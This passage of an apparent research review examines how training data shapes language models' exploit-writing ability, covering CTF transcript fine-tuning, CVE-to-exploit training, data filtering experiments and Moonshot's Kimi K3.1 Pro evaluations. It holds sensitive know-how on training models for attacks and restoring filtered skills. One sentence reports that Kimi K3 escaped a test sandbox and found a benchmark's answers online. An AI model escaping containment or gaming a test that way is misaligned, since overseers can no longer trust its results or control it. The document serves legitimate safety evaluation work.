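A model trained on the solution to a test puzzle would have an unfair advantage. To prevent this, Zhuo and colleagues excluded writeups from every competition that the benchmarks draw on. This is fairly strict, since it also removes writeups for puzzles that the benchmarks don't use. The training data could still include similar puzzles from other competitions. The original training data for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 may also have included writeups for the test puzzles, and fine-tuning could have made Qwen3 better at using what it had memorized.

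The puzzles are also a loose measure of the ability to write exploits. Only 66 of the 323 involve exploiting a vulnerable program or website. The rest are mostly cryptography, reverse engineering, forensics and miscellaneous tricks. An overall score doesn't show how many of the 37 extra solutions were exploits. Competition organisers also make sure each puzzle has a solution, while an attacker with an advisory doesn't know whether the flaw can lead to anything useful.

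Even so, the method is cheap and needs only public text and an open-weight model, both of which an attacker could get as easily as a researcher. The researchers acknowledge that removing the need for running systems may make it easier to train models for attacks.

### CTF-Dojo

The same researchers then tried training on puzzles that do run. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), they took 658 puzzles from an archive maintained by Arizona State University and had DeepSeek-V3 write the files to set each one up. 650 of the puzzles started and responded correctly in all three rounds of automatic checks.

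DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder then attempted the puzzles, and the researchers kept only attempts that captured the real flag. They limited each puzzle to two transcripts so that easy ones wouldn't dominate. This left 486 transcripts from 274 puzzles, about a twentieth as many transcripts as in Cyber-Zero. They trained the three Qwen3 models on these transcripts and ran the same tests.

| Model | Before training | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 transcripts) | After CTF-Dojo (486 transcripts) |
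|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 23.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

With the small set of verified transcripts, the largest model gained 9.9 points and did almost as well as with the large simulated set. The figure of 11.6 in the CTF-Dojo paper's conference abstract appears to be calculated from the same uncorrected baseline as Cyber-Zero's 13.1. Training on only 100 transcripts didn't help every model; the 14-billion-parameter model did no better than before.

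The protection against overlap was narrower this time. The researchers removed three puzzles that also appeared in the tests, but they don't describe leaving out whole competitions.

### What the hints changed

In CTF-Dojo, too, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder had help from writeups. The researchers collected 8,361 writeups, matched 252 of them to the puzzles and removed the flags. When a puzzle had a matching writeup, the model got it in the prompt, with instructions to use it for inspiration without referring to it. The researchers later deleted the writeups from the transcripts and checked a fifth of the transcripts by hand for traces of the writeups' wording. The student models were therefore trained on what the teacher models did after reading a writeup, but not on the writeup itself.

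The researchers tested six models on the puzzles with and without the hints. The table shows the share of all 658 puzzles that each model solved.

| Model | Without writeups | With writeups |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 46.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.0% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 23.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.9% | 21.1% |

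The average number of solved puzzles rose from 168 to 217. This increase understates how much a writeup helped, because only 150 puzzles had one. If all 49 additional solutions came from those puzzles, a writeup raised the chance of solving a puzzle by about 33 percentage points.

The gain was smallest for binary exploitation, the category closest to the picture program from the first section. Averaged over the six models, the success rate rose from about 8% to 11% in this category, compared with 35% to 50% for miscellaneous puzzles. This fits the pattern in the browser and Windows experiments, where models with the same public material often failed at the weaponising stage. But the binary puzzles may also have had fewer matching writeups, which would reduce the average gain.

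The models also solved more puzzles when the researchers varied details of the test machines, such as file locations and network ports, between attempts. DeepSeek-V3 solved 217 in four attempts, up from 156, and Qwen3-Coder solved 211, up from 169. Some of this improvement probably came from getting around faulty set-ups, since a new configuration could work where the last one hadn't.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that writeups are crucial for training, particularly when the model producing the transcripts is weak. Their experiment shows only that writeups help a weak model solve more puzzles, and a separate test shows that student models generally improve with more transcripts. They didn't compare students trained on transcripts produced with writeups to students trained on transcripts produced without them.

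The models solved at least 124 of the 274 puzzles in the training transcripts without a writeup, since only 150 of all 658 puzzles had one. Removing writeups from a training set would make this kind of training harder, but a developer or attacker with enough runnable puzzles could apparently still train much of the same skill.

### Fine-tuning on CVE text and exploits

Chen and colleagues at the networking company Cisco used flaws in real products instead of competition puzzles. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write an exploit when given a CVE description, database details and any available advisory. The training examples covered about 4,500 CVEs and came from ExploitDB, a public archive of attack code. The model had no tools and couldn't test its answers.

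Some raw exploits from the archive are incomplete or fake, some cover several flaws at once, and some are just links or notes. The researchers discarded exploits that were very short, weren't text, had no CVE number, or targeted flaws found only in Windows. They then searched the rest for patterns typical of each kind of attack. Next, a language model separated code from comments and combined scattered pieces into one script, dropping any exploit that lacked enough detail. Finally, Kimi K2.5 rewrote each exploit to make it clearer and more complete, and added the reasoning behind it. At the median, this reasoning was about four times as long as the final answer.

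The test set had 68 other CVEs. Of these, 46 allowed remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's machine. The other 22 allowed path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. GPT-5.2 scored each answer out of 26 points by comparing it with a published exploit, and nobody ran the exploits.

The average score on remote code execution rose 43%, from 6.58 to 9.38, but the score on path traversal fell from 13.53 to 10.18. The researchers suggest that path traversal relies more on memorising simple patterns, while remote code execution needs longer reasoning. As support, they report that some badly configured training runs, which made the model memorise too much, had the opposite effect on the two groups.

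The improvement on remote code execution is weak evidence that the model became better at attacking systems. More than half of the gain came from two criteria, safety (for example, avoiding destructive commands) and reproducibility. The score for targeting the right flaw in the right way rose only from 0.77 to 1.03 out of five. Better documentation of the code added slightly more to the total than better targeting. An attacker wouldn't need several of the qualities that earned points, and a well-presented script can still fail when someone runs it.

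The scores may also reflect a model's willingness to answer. GPT-5 got 4.10 points on remote code execution, less than the older GPT-4o's 7.09. In early tests with simple prompts, GPT-5 refused more than 82% of requests for exploits, so its low score probably doesn't mean it was less capable.

Chen and colleagues credit the improvement to clean, structured data and argue that data quality can matter as much as a model's size. Their cleaning made the examples more consistent, and they report that the rewritten exploits were more complete and logical than the originals. But they give no scores for a model trained on the raw exploits, so it is unknown how much the cleaning helped. Kimi K2.5 also supplied new reasoning and code, so the student model learned from a stronger model as well as from cleaner data.

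They also tested how the information in the prompt affected the scores of 17 existing models. Scores rose substantially when structured details from the US vulnerability database were added to the description and CVE number. Adding advisories and related material from GitHub then produced a smaller gain.

Each training example in this study paired a description with a working or repaired exploit, so the examples were operational material. A filter that removed exploits but kept CVE text would have broken up these pairs. To estimate the filter's effect, the researchers would have needed a second model trained on the descriptions alone. Separate experiments have examined whether models can combine facts learned from different documents, and Moonshot's removal of cyber material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training is closer to a practical test of a filter.

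## What models recover after material is filtered out

To see what a model loses without attack material, researchers have to train one from scratch on text that excludes it. Two of the most detailed experiments of this kind filtered out biology and medicine rather than computer security. A filtered model might still gain the missing knowledge from later training, read it in a prompt or infer it from the remaining text.

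### Filtering biology out of training data

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a language model that knew little about biological weapons but was otherwise ordinary. They measured its knowledge of such weapons with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of related but fairly harmless facts in fields such as virology and genetic engineering.

Their filter had two stages. The first searched the training documents for typical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on these subjects. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and were kept without further review. In the second stage, a small classifier scored the flagged documents in context, since a word like "pathogen" also appears in articles about washing salad. The researchers set the classifier to discard any document that scored about 0.01 or higher out of 1, because they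 preferred losing harmless text to keeping dangerous text. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

They also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage with more specialised text. Adding the classifier in the final stage reduced the share removed there to about 5%.

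The table gives the results for each combination. In the second test, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

| Main stage | Final stage | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
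| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters lowered the second score to about the level of guessing and changed general knowledge scores by less than two percentage points. On ordinary multiple choice, though, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that lead may come from test technique, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio questions. The researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but they suspect that models can still learn general tricks for such tests.

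The unfiltered model also had limited biology knowledge, because the researchers trained it only until it scored 50% on the full test. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can keep biology knowledge out of a fairly weak model, which is easier than keeping it out of a strong one.

### Later training and documents in the prompt

An attacker who downloads a model can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on the same 24,453 documents, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' scores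 on dangerous biology.

The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who could run it could probably run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing time, and they note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Data is a much smaller obstacle for exploits, because ExploitDB and the writeups on CTFtime are public, and Zhuo and colleagues improved Qwen3 models on hacking puzzles with only 486 transcripts. But nobody had filtered attack material out of those models for the experiment, and a filtered model might need far more transcripts.

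An attacker can also skip the training and paste the missing text into the prompt. In the open-book test, the filtered models could answer from an abstract in the prompt, but models with circuit breaking often failed even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining the two methods therefore protected against more attacks than either one alone. But no combination was effective when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

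O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little when a person can find the text, because that person can read it without help. That reasoning doesn't apply to an advisory, because an agent can write the exploit for the reader.

Before that experiment, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argued in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that even exact unlearning can't control what a model does. Unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data, but a user can supply the removed knowledge in the prompt. They concluded that developers would also need to filter content while people use the model. The same objection applies to filtering training data, because a perfect filter would produce the same kind of model as exact unlearning.

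The objection is especially strong for newly disclosed flaws. An advisory published after a model's training ended isn't in its training data, whether or not that data was filtered, so filtering can affect only how well the model uses the advisory.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards a whole page. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, describes a finer method, in which a classifier marks individual tokens. In one version, called loss masking, the marked tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, the researchers also replace them with a placeholder, which removes them from the input. An article on crop science could stay in the training data without its two sentences on vaccines.

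Rathi and Radford tried to keep language models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that, for any given loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens damaged biology less than filtering whole documents. The largest model trained with medical tokens replaced scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. On open questions about health, its answers were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. It did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology but no worse in other subjects.

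The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The gap in computing power grew with model size for both methods.

These figures measure how little medicine the models learned from filtered data, not how much training it would take to restore it. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered one. The model with replaced tokens needed roughly nine times as much text as the document-filtered model, and 13 times as much as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through a leading unlearning method. Token filtering therefore considerably increases the text needed for relearning, but by a factor far below 7,000.

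To help defenders, a filtered model must also be able to recognise the subject that was filtered out. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states, and these could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. The classifiers were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. If security works the same way, a filtered model might recognise that a request involves an attack but not what kind, which defenders usually need to know.

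The filtered models could also learn to refuse. After training on examples, the model with replaced tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and seldom refused ordinary ones. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Even small amounts of material that a filter misses may matter, because models can learn from fragments. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. A filter for exploits would have the same problem with a command quoted in the middle of a news article. Rathi and Radford simulated a worse classifier by flipping some of its labels at random, and even a modest increase in errors made the filter much less effective. In larger models, a stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier, but the models then learned everything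 else somewhat less well.

They are cautious about dual-use information, where a developer cares more about how the model behaves with a particular user than about what it knows. One suggestion is to offer the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one. A developer could make the unfiltered model by training the filtered one on the removed material.

Their classifier also selects text about medicine, which isn't necessarily the text that most improves medical ability. The mismatch is probably greater for exploits, because material on debuggers, compilers and memory management teaches much of what an exploit writer needs, but a filter for attacks wouldn't target it.

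### Inferring a fact that no document states

Even a perfect filter might leave enough hints for a model to work out what was missing. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this with a geography puzzle. The researchers invented names such as "City 50337" for five real cities and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions from them to other places. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. That puts the city on a circle around Sydney, and a few more distances leave only one possible location, Paris. No single document identified the city, and every place mentioned in the documents was at least 2,000 km away from it.

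The model was fine-tuned on about 5,000 examples for each city and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It named the right city 56% of the time and gave 57% probability to the correct local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries. A model without this fine-tuning essentially failed when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, so the fine-tuned model had probably worked out the cities during training.

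The same method was unreliable on harder problems. Models that saw only inputs and outputs could state a simple rule, such as adding 14 to a number, but had trouble with rules that combined multiplication and addition. When the examples came from a mix of two unnamed rules, the models did better than guessing but still poorly. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, but Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to manage the more complicated inferences that would matter for safety.

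The puzzle was also generous to the model. Every document was about the hidden facts, whereas real training data would bury the hints in unrelated text. And GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris. It only had to work out that the new name referred to a place it knew. To infer an exploit technique missing from its training data, a model would have to invent the technique, which is a different task. (The number rules are a little closer, since models also learned to add unusual constants such as 883.)

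In related experiments, researchers trained models on descriptions of behaviour instead. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts a 2023 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training data included no German conversations with Pangolin. The model could already speak German, so the description only changed when it used that ability.

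In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on the names of fictional chatbots and descriptions of their behaviour, without any dialogues. The model could then name at least one of the chatbots from examples of its responses. In later training, it also behaved more like the chatbot than a model that hadn't been trained on the descriptions, so the descriptions helped it learn the behaviour. If this extends to exploits, the prose that a filter keeps could help a model learn faster from attack code that someone later adds to its training data. Imitating a chatbot's manner is much easier than exploiting a browser, so the result is only a reason to test for this effect.

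### Combining facts from separate documents

A filter could also remove a dangerous conclusion but leave the facts that support it in different documents. Researchers study this with two-hop questions, which require a model to look up one fact and use it to look up another.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented families so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. One document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on hundreds of such pairs and then asked questions like where Russ's spouse was born. The models answered well when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though they could recall both facts perfectly.

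The models could sometimes answer immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt, or if one of the facts was real. For example, after Llama 3 8B learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the language's creator. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly, compared with 65% when asked directly about the real-world fact.

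Newer models are much better at this. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models using only real facts, with questions such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in (1900 + the atomic number of technetium)?" The table shows how often models answered correctly without written reasoning. For Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4, the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave them extra processing time before the answer.

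| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model did about as well as chance. The Gemini figures are less certain because Greenblatt couldn't turn off the model's reasoning and had to use a workaround. He counted answers with visible reasoning as wrong, but the model may have used hidden reasoning in some of the others.

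Part of the earlier failure seems to have come from how fine-tuning stores a fact. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) taught three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters false replacements for real facts, such as a new citizenship for a person. The models could almost always repeat the new fact, but they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that depended on it, such as who the head of state of the person's country was, compared with just over half for the original facts. The models' internal representation of the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" still resembled that of the old country at the point where they looked up the head of state. When Shi changed the training so that it resembled the new country's representation at that point, the success rate rose to between 62% and 71%.

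The failures with fine-tuned facts are therefore poor evidence that a model won't combine facts from its original training. They matter even less for exploits, because an agent can write out its reasoning. If one document says that the picture program doesn't check caption lengths, and another explains what an attacker can do with that kind of mistake, an agent that has learned both can write down the first fact and then use the second. Removing only the document that connects them would therefore achieve little.

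Two-hop tests leave out most of the work of building an exploit. Each question has a single answer that follows from facts the model has learned, while building an exploit may take many steps, some of which depend on how a particular machine behaves.

### How far the biology results apply to exploits

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It seems to work less well for tendencies that don't require such knowledge, such as using toxic language. Exploit writing falls somewhere between the two. Some of it requires specialised knowledge, such as how to escape a browser's sandbox. But much of it is reading code, writing code and working out why a program crashed, and a developer can't remove those skills without ruining the model for programmers.

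Mistakes are also quicker to find and correct on a computer than in a laboratory. Someone who gets a laboratory procedure wrong may lose days and materials, and a language model can't check the procedure by itself. An agent attacking a test machine can see within seconds whether the program crashed and try something else. If an advisory for the picture program omits where the caption length is stored, the agent can change one part of the file at a time until it finds out. Ullah and colleagues' agents reproduced far fewer flaws without this kind of feedback.

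Some of the information an exploit needs isn't in any document, such as where a particular version of a program keeps its data in memory. Human attackers also have to find this out on the machine, so a filter can't remove it. A model trained without any text about the flaw can still measure it.

Trial and error is less useful when the model lacks the right technique. In ExploitBench, the eight public models could test their attacks on a running browser engine, but almost all of their attacks stopped at the sandbox, which Mythos Preview often got past. Since the weaker models had feedback, they must have lacked skill or knowledge. If part of the gap was specialised knowledge, a filter that removed such techniques might hinder weaponising bugs much more than triggering them. The comparison can't show how much of the gap was due to specialised knowledge, because the models differed in far more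 than their training on attacks.

The biology and medicine experiments can't settle this either, because their largest model had 6.9 billion parameters and none of the models worked as an agent with tools. Rathi and Radford also warn that filtering could become less effective again in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from a handful in the prompt. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much closer test because it is a large model that can use tools, and Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training.

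## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of cyber data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a measurement of how leaving cyber material out of part of a large model's training affects its ability to write exploits. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's own exploit-writing test. The released version, trained without it, solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

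Developers rarely publish such comparisons. This one is also close to an open-book test of a filtered model against an otherwise identical unfiltered one, because both versions got a hint about each flaw.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot's model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as the company scaled up the later stages of training, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the skill to security content in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Mid-training comes between the first broad pass over text and the final tuning of behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept ordinary programming and debugging tasks.

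The company did this because it was about to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights can run and alter the model, and the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

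*Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian security site SecurityLab, gives the fullest description of the test. The targets include the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server, Node.js (which runs JavaScript on servers), the JavaScript engine in Apple's Safari browser and a graphics component for virtual machines. Moonshot chose real, recently disclosed flaws. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must write an exploit that runs code of its choice in an isolated environment, and retrieve a secret string as proof. It has three attempts at each task, with no tight limit on time or the amount of text it generates.

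A crash alone scores no points, so the test covers weaponising a bug as well as triggering it. According to Maier, the software's defences were also on, unlike in ExploitGym's main test. But the hint makes the bug easier to locate, and may also make it easier to trigger if it contains as much as a good CVE description. As Antipov points out, a score of 81% on prepared tasks doesn't mean the model could break into eight out of ten programs picked at random.

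### A difference of perhaps two tasks

The failure rate doubled after the removal, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the released model still solved four-fifths of the tasks. The drop in performance could be due to chance if there were few tasks, and neither Maier nor Antipov gives the number. Moonshot also tested V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek, and it scored 85.7%. All four scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that there were 21 tasks or a multiple of 21.

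| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The figure of 21 tasks is an inference from the four models' scores. If each score is the share of tasks solved, a test with up to about 220 tasks could produce all four scores only if the number of tasks were a multiple of 21. With 42 tasks, all four models would have had to solve an even number, which would happen by chance about one time in 16.

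With the cyber data removed, the released model solved two fewer tasks on a 21-task test than the other version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so only the tasks on which their results differed provide evidence about the removal's effect. The clearest evidence of a loss would be if the released model failed two tasks that the other version solved and solved none that the other version failed. Even then, if the removal had no effect and each difference was equally likely to favor either version, both would go against the released model one time in four. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a loss of 32 percentage points to a gain of 13.

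The released model's ten-task lead over K3 is much harder to attribute to luck. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would arise less than one time in 200.

The removal may also have done more damage than the scores show, because a model that used to succeed on all three attempts at a task and now succeeds on only one still gets full credit. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the two scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 54% and 42%. These rates are only illustrative, since real tasks vary in difficulty. Moonshot could settle the question by publishing single-attempt results.

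However, the drop in score may overstate the loss of skill. The mid-training data could have included advisories or exploits for some of the flaws in the test, and the unfiltered version could have memorized them. The security tasks in reinforcement learning may also have resembled the test, giving that version practice at the format. In either case, removing this material would lower the score without making the model much worse at attacking a new flaw.

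Copying could instead hide a loss. Constantin mentions that K3 escaped from a test sandbox in August and found a benchmark's answers online. If K3.1 Pro did something similar here, it could have used published exploits, and the training data would have made no difference on those tasks.

### The attack material that stayed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so it started with what K3 had already learned. Moonshot apparently didn't remove cyber data from K3's pre-training, the first broad pass over text, which probably included plenty of advisories, writeups and attack code. Depending on when in K3's training the new work began, K3.1 Pro may also have kept whatever K3 had learned from its own security training. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data from the start in their biology experiment.

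Moonshot's comparison therefore measures the effect of leaving cyber material out of a model's further training. That effect is better judged against the improvement over K3 than against the total score. If there were 21 tasks, the unfiltered version solved 12 more than K3 and the released version 10 more, so the removal reduced the improvement by about a sixth.

The comparison also can't separate the effects of prose and code. Moonshot removed cyber data as a whole, including any explanations and exploits it contained, and removed the practice tasks at the same time. To measure what each contributed, the company would have needed more versions of the model, such as one trained with the advisories and writeups but without the exploits, and another without only the practice tasks.

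Even so, the result suggests a limit on what a narrower filter could achieve at this stage of training. If removing the prose, the code and the practice tasks together lowers the score by about ten points, removing only the code would probably lower it by less, though the wide margin of error applies here too. The released model solved 17 tasks without the writeups and advisories that Moonshot had cut, so it can't have needed those documents to solve them. It may still have relied on similar ones from K3's pre-training.

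It is also unclear how thoroughly Moonshot removed the material. Maier notes that the announcement gives no information about the training data. Many security patches, for example, could have stayed in the general coding data. A small drop in Moonshot's test could therefore mean either that the removed material hardly mattered or that a lot of similar material remained.

### Where the remaining skill comes from

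According to Antipov, Moonshot's explanation is that a model automatically gets better at hacking as it gets better at programming, finding bugs and carrying out long sequences of steps. This is plausible because the jobs overlap. A programmer fixing a crash has to work out which input caused it and what happened in memory, and an exploit writer starts with the same questions.

The rise from K3's 33% to the released model's 81% is better evidence for this than the small drop from 90.5%. The additional training more than doubled the score, even though Moonshot kept as much cyber material out of it as it could.

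In April 2026, Anthropic gave a similar account of Mythos Preview. It said it had not explicitly trained the model to write exploits, and it attributed the skill to general improvements in areas such as coding and reasoning. The company tested its models on about 7,000 entry points into roughly 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each on a five-tier scale. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached the third tier once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth tier, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

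A developer can truthfully say that it didn't train a model to hack even when the training data contains plenty about hacking. Moonshot was in that position until it checked and found security content in one training stage and security tasks in another. Anthropic did not say in its statement whether Mythos Preview's training included similar material. Maier concludes from the Moonshot case that offensive skill "emerges from general training data", which is fair as long as general data includes the attack material mixed into it. Neither company has shown that a model would acquire the skill from code alone.

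Coding practice might teach a model to invent attack techniques for itself, in which case filtering its pre-training data would achieve little. Or K3 might have learned about the techniques in pre-training but been too poor at planning, testing and persisting to use them until the extra training improved these skills. In that case, a filter on the pre-training data could do much more than Moonshot's did. Moonshot's experiment is compatible with either explanation, because both versions of the model had the same pre-training data.

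### Kimi K3's results in July

Three months before K3.1 Pro came out, K3 seemed good at coding but poor at attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 in July, before Moonshot published its weights. They reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table compares K3 with GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks, and with the average for the leading US models.

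| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench bugs on which the model ran its own code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed in a simulated network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The gap in the first row drew the press coverage, including Shen's (2026) *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 could score 32% without completing a full exploit because ExploitBench also gives credit for the earlier stages, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains.

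The simulated attack took place on a company network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI and CAISI turned off the US models' safeguards for the tests, while K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attacks.

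The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation for the weak results. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, that is, training a model on Fable's answers. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about attacks, so its models' answers would contain a lot of good programming and little offensive security work. If the accusation is true, K3 learned partly from data that Anthropic's safeguards had in effect filtered.

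The evidence for this conjecture is thin. The Decoder thinks the test results support it because they revealed skills in the US models that are held back in the public versions. But K3 would have produced the same results if it had simply been some months behind. Such a lag is normal for open-weight models, and AISI put it at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published that summer.

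K3's score wasn't unusual for a good coding model either. If its 32% is the average share of ExploitBench's 16 abilities that it reached, K3 averaged about five, the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

K3.1 Pro's improvement also counts against the conjecture. If K3 had been limited mainly by a shortage of offensive examples, more training without such examples should not have raised its score on Moonshot's test so much. The comparison is imperfect because Moonshot's tasks cover many kinds of software, while ExploitBench covers a single browser engine. K3.1 Pro's score on ExploitBench would be a more direct check.

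### Tests of the released model

Moonshot published the weights in November. AISI then compared the model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. The two did about equally well (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), and neither completed the hardest network. No open-weight model had reached that level before.

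Mythos 5 had also done well at turning Firefox crashes into exploits, but AISI's networks test whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack across several machines. Writing a new exploit may be only a small part of that. K3.1 Pro could match Mythos 5 on these networks and still be worse at attacking a browser.

Moonshot claimed that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI found it level with a model released four months earlier, which is slightly less favourable. This finding still fits Moonshot's aim of not advancing the overall frontier, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by then. AISI concluded that the lag between open and closed models had broadly held, but that the models anyone can download had become more capable.

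AISI's comparison included only the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it can't show how much effect the removal had. It does show that the model was still very capable of carrying out attacks afterward. Its true capability may be a little higher than the tests suggest, because AISI said in its summer analysis that its standard setup probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, since it hadn't looked for ways to improve their performance.

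### Whether fine-tuning would restore the loss

Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro can train it on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. Antipov wrote in October that nobody knew how hard it would be to restore the model's cyber skills this way, and that Moonshot had presented no independent evidence that its method would hold up. Only indirect evidence has appeared since then.

A small group can evidently train open-weight models for security work. *Feyospace-v1* describes how an independent team of seven did so with existing models, partly to bring out abilities that had remained "latent or weakened" after earlier training. The team warned that producing and filtering demonstrations from a stronger model can cost more than training the student model. An attacker's main expense might therefore be good demonstrations, although a few hundred were enough to help in the CTF-Dojo experiment.

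*MiST* (2026) describes nearly the reverse of Moonshot's removal. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B extra mid-training on cybersecurity and found that this made it a better starting point than the original model for reinforcement learning on three tasks: matching a CVE to its type of weakness, predicting a CVE's severity rating, and identifying the type of weakness in a piece of code. If exploit writing works the same way, removing cyber data from mid-training could make a model slower to learn attacks later, even if its score straight after training hardly changes. But classifying flaws is much easier than exploiting them, and Qwen3-8B is far smaller than K3.1 Pro.

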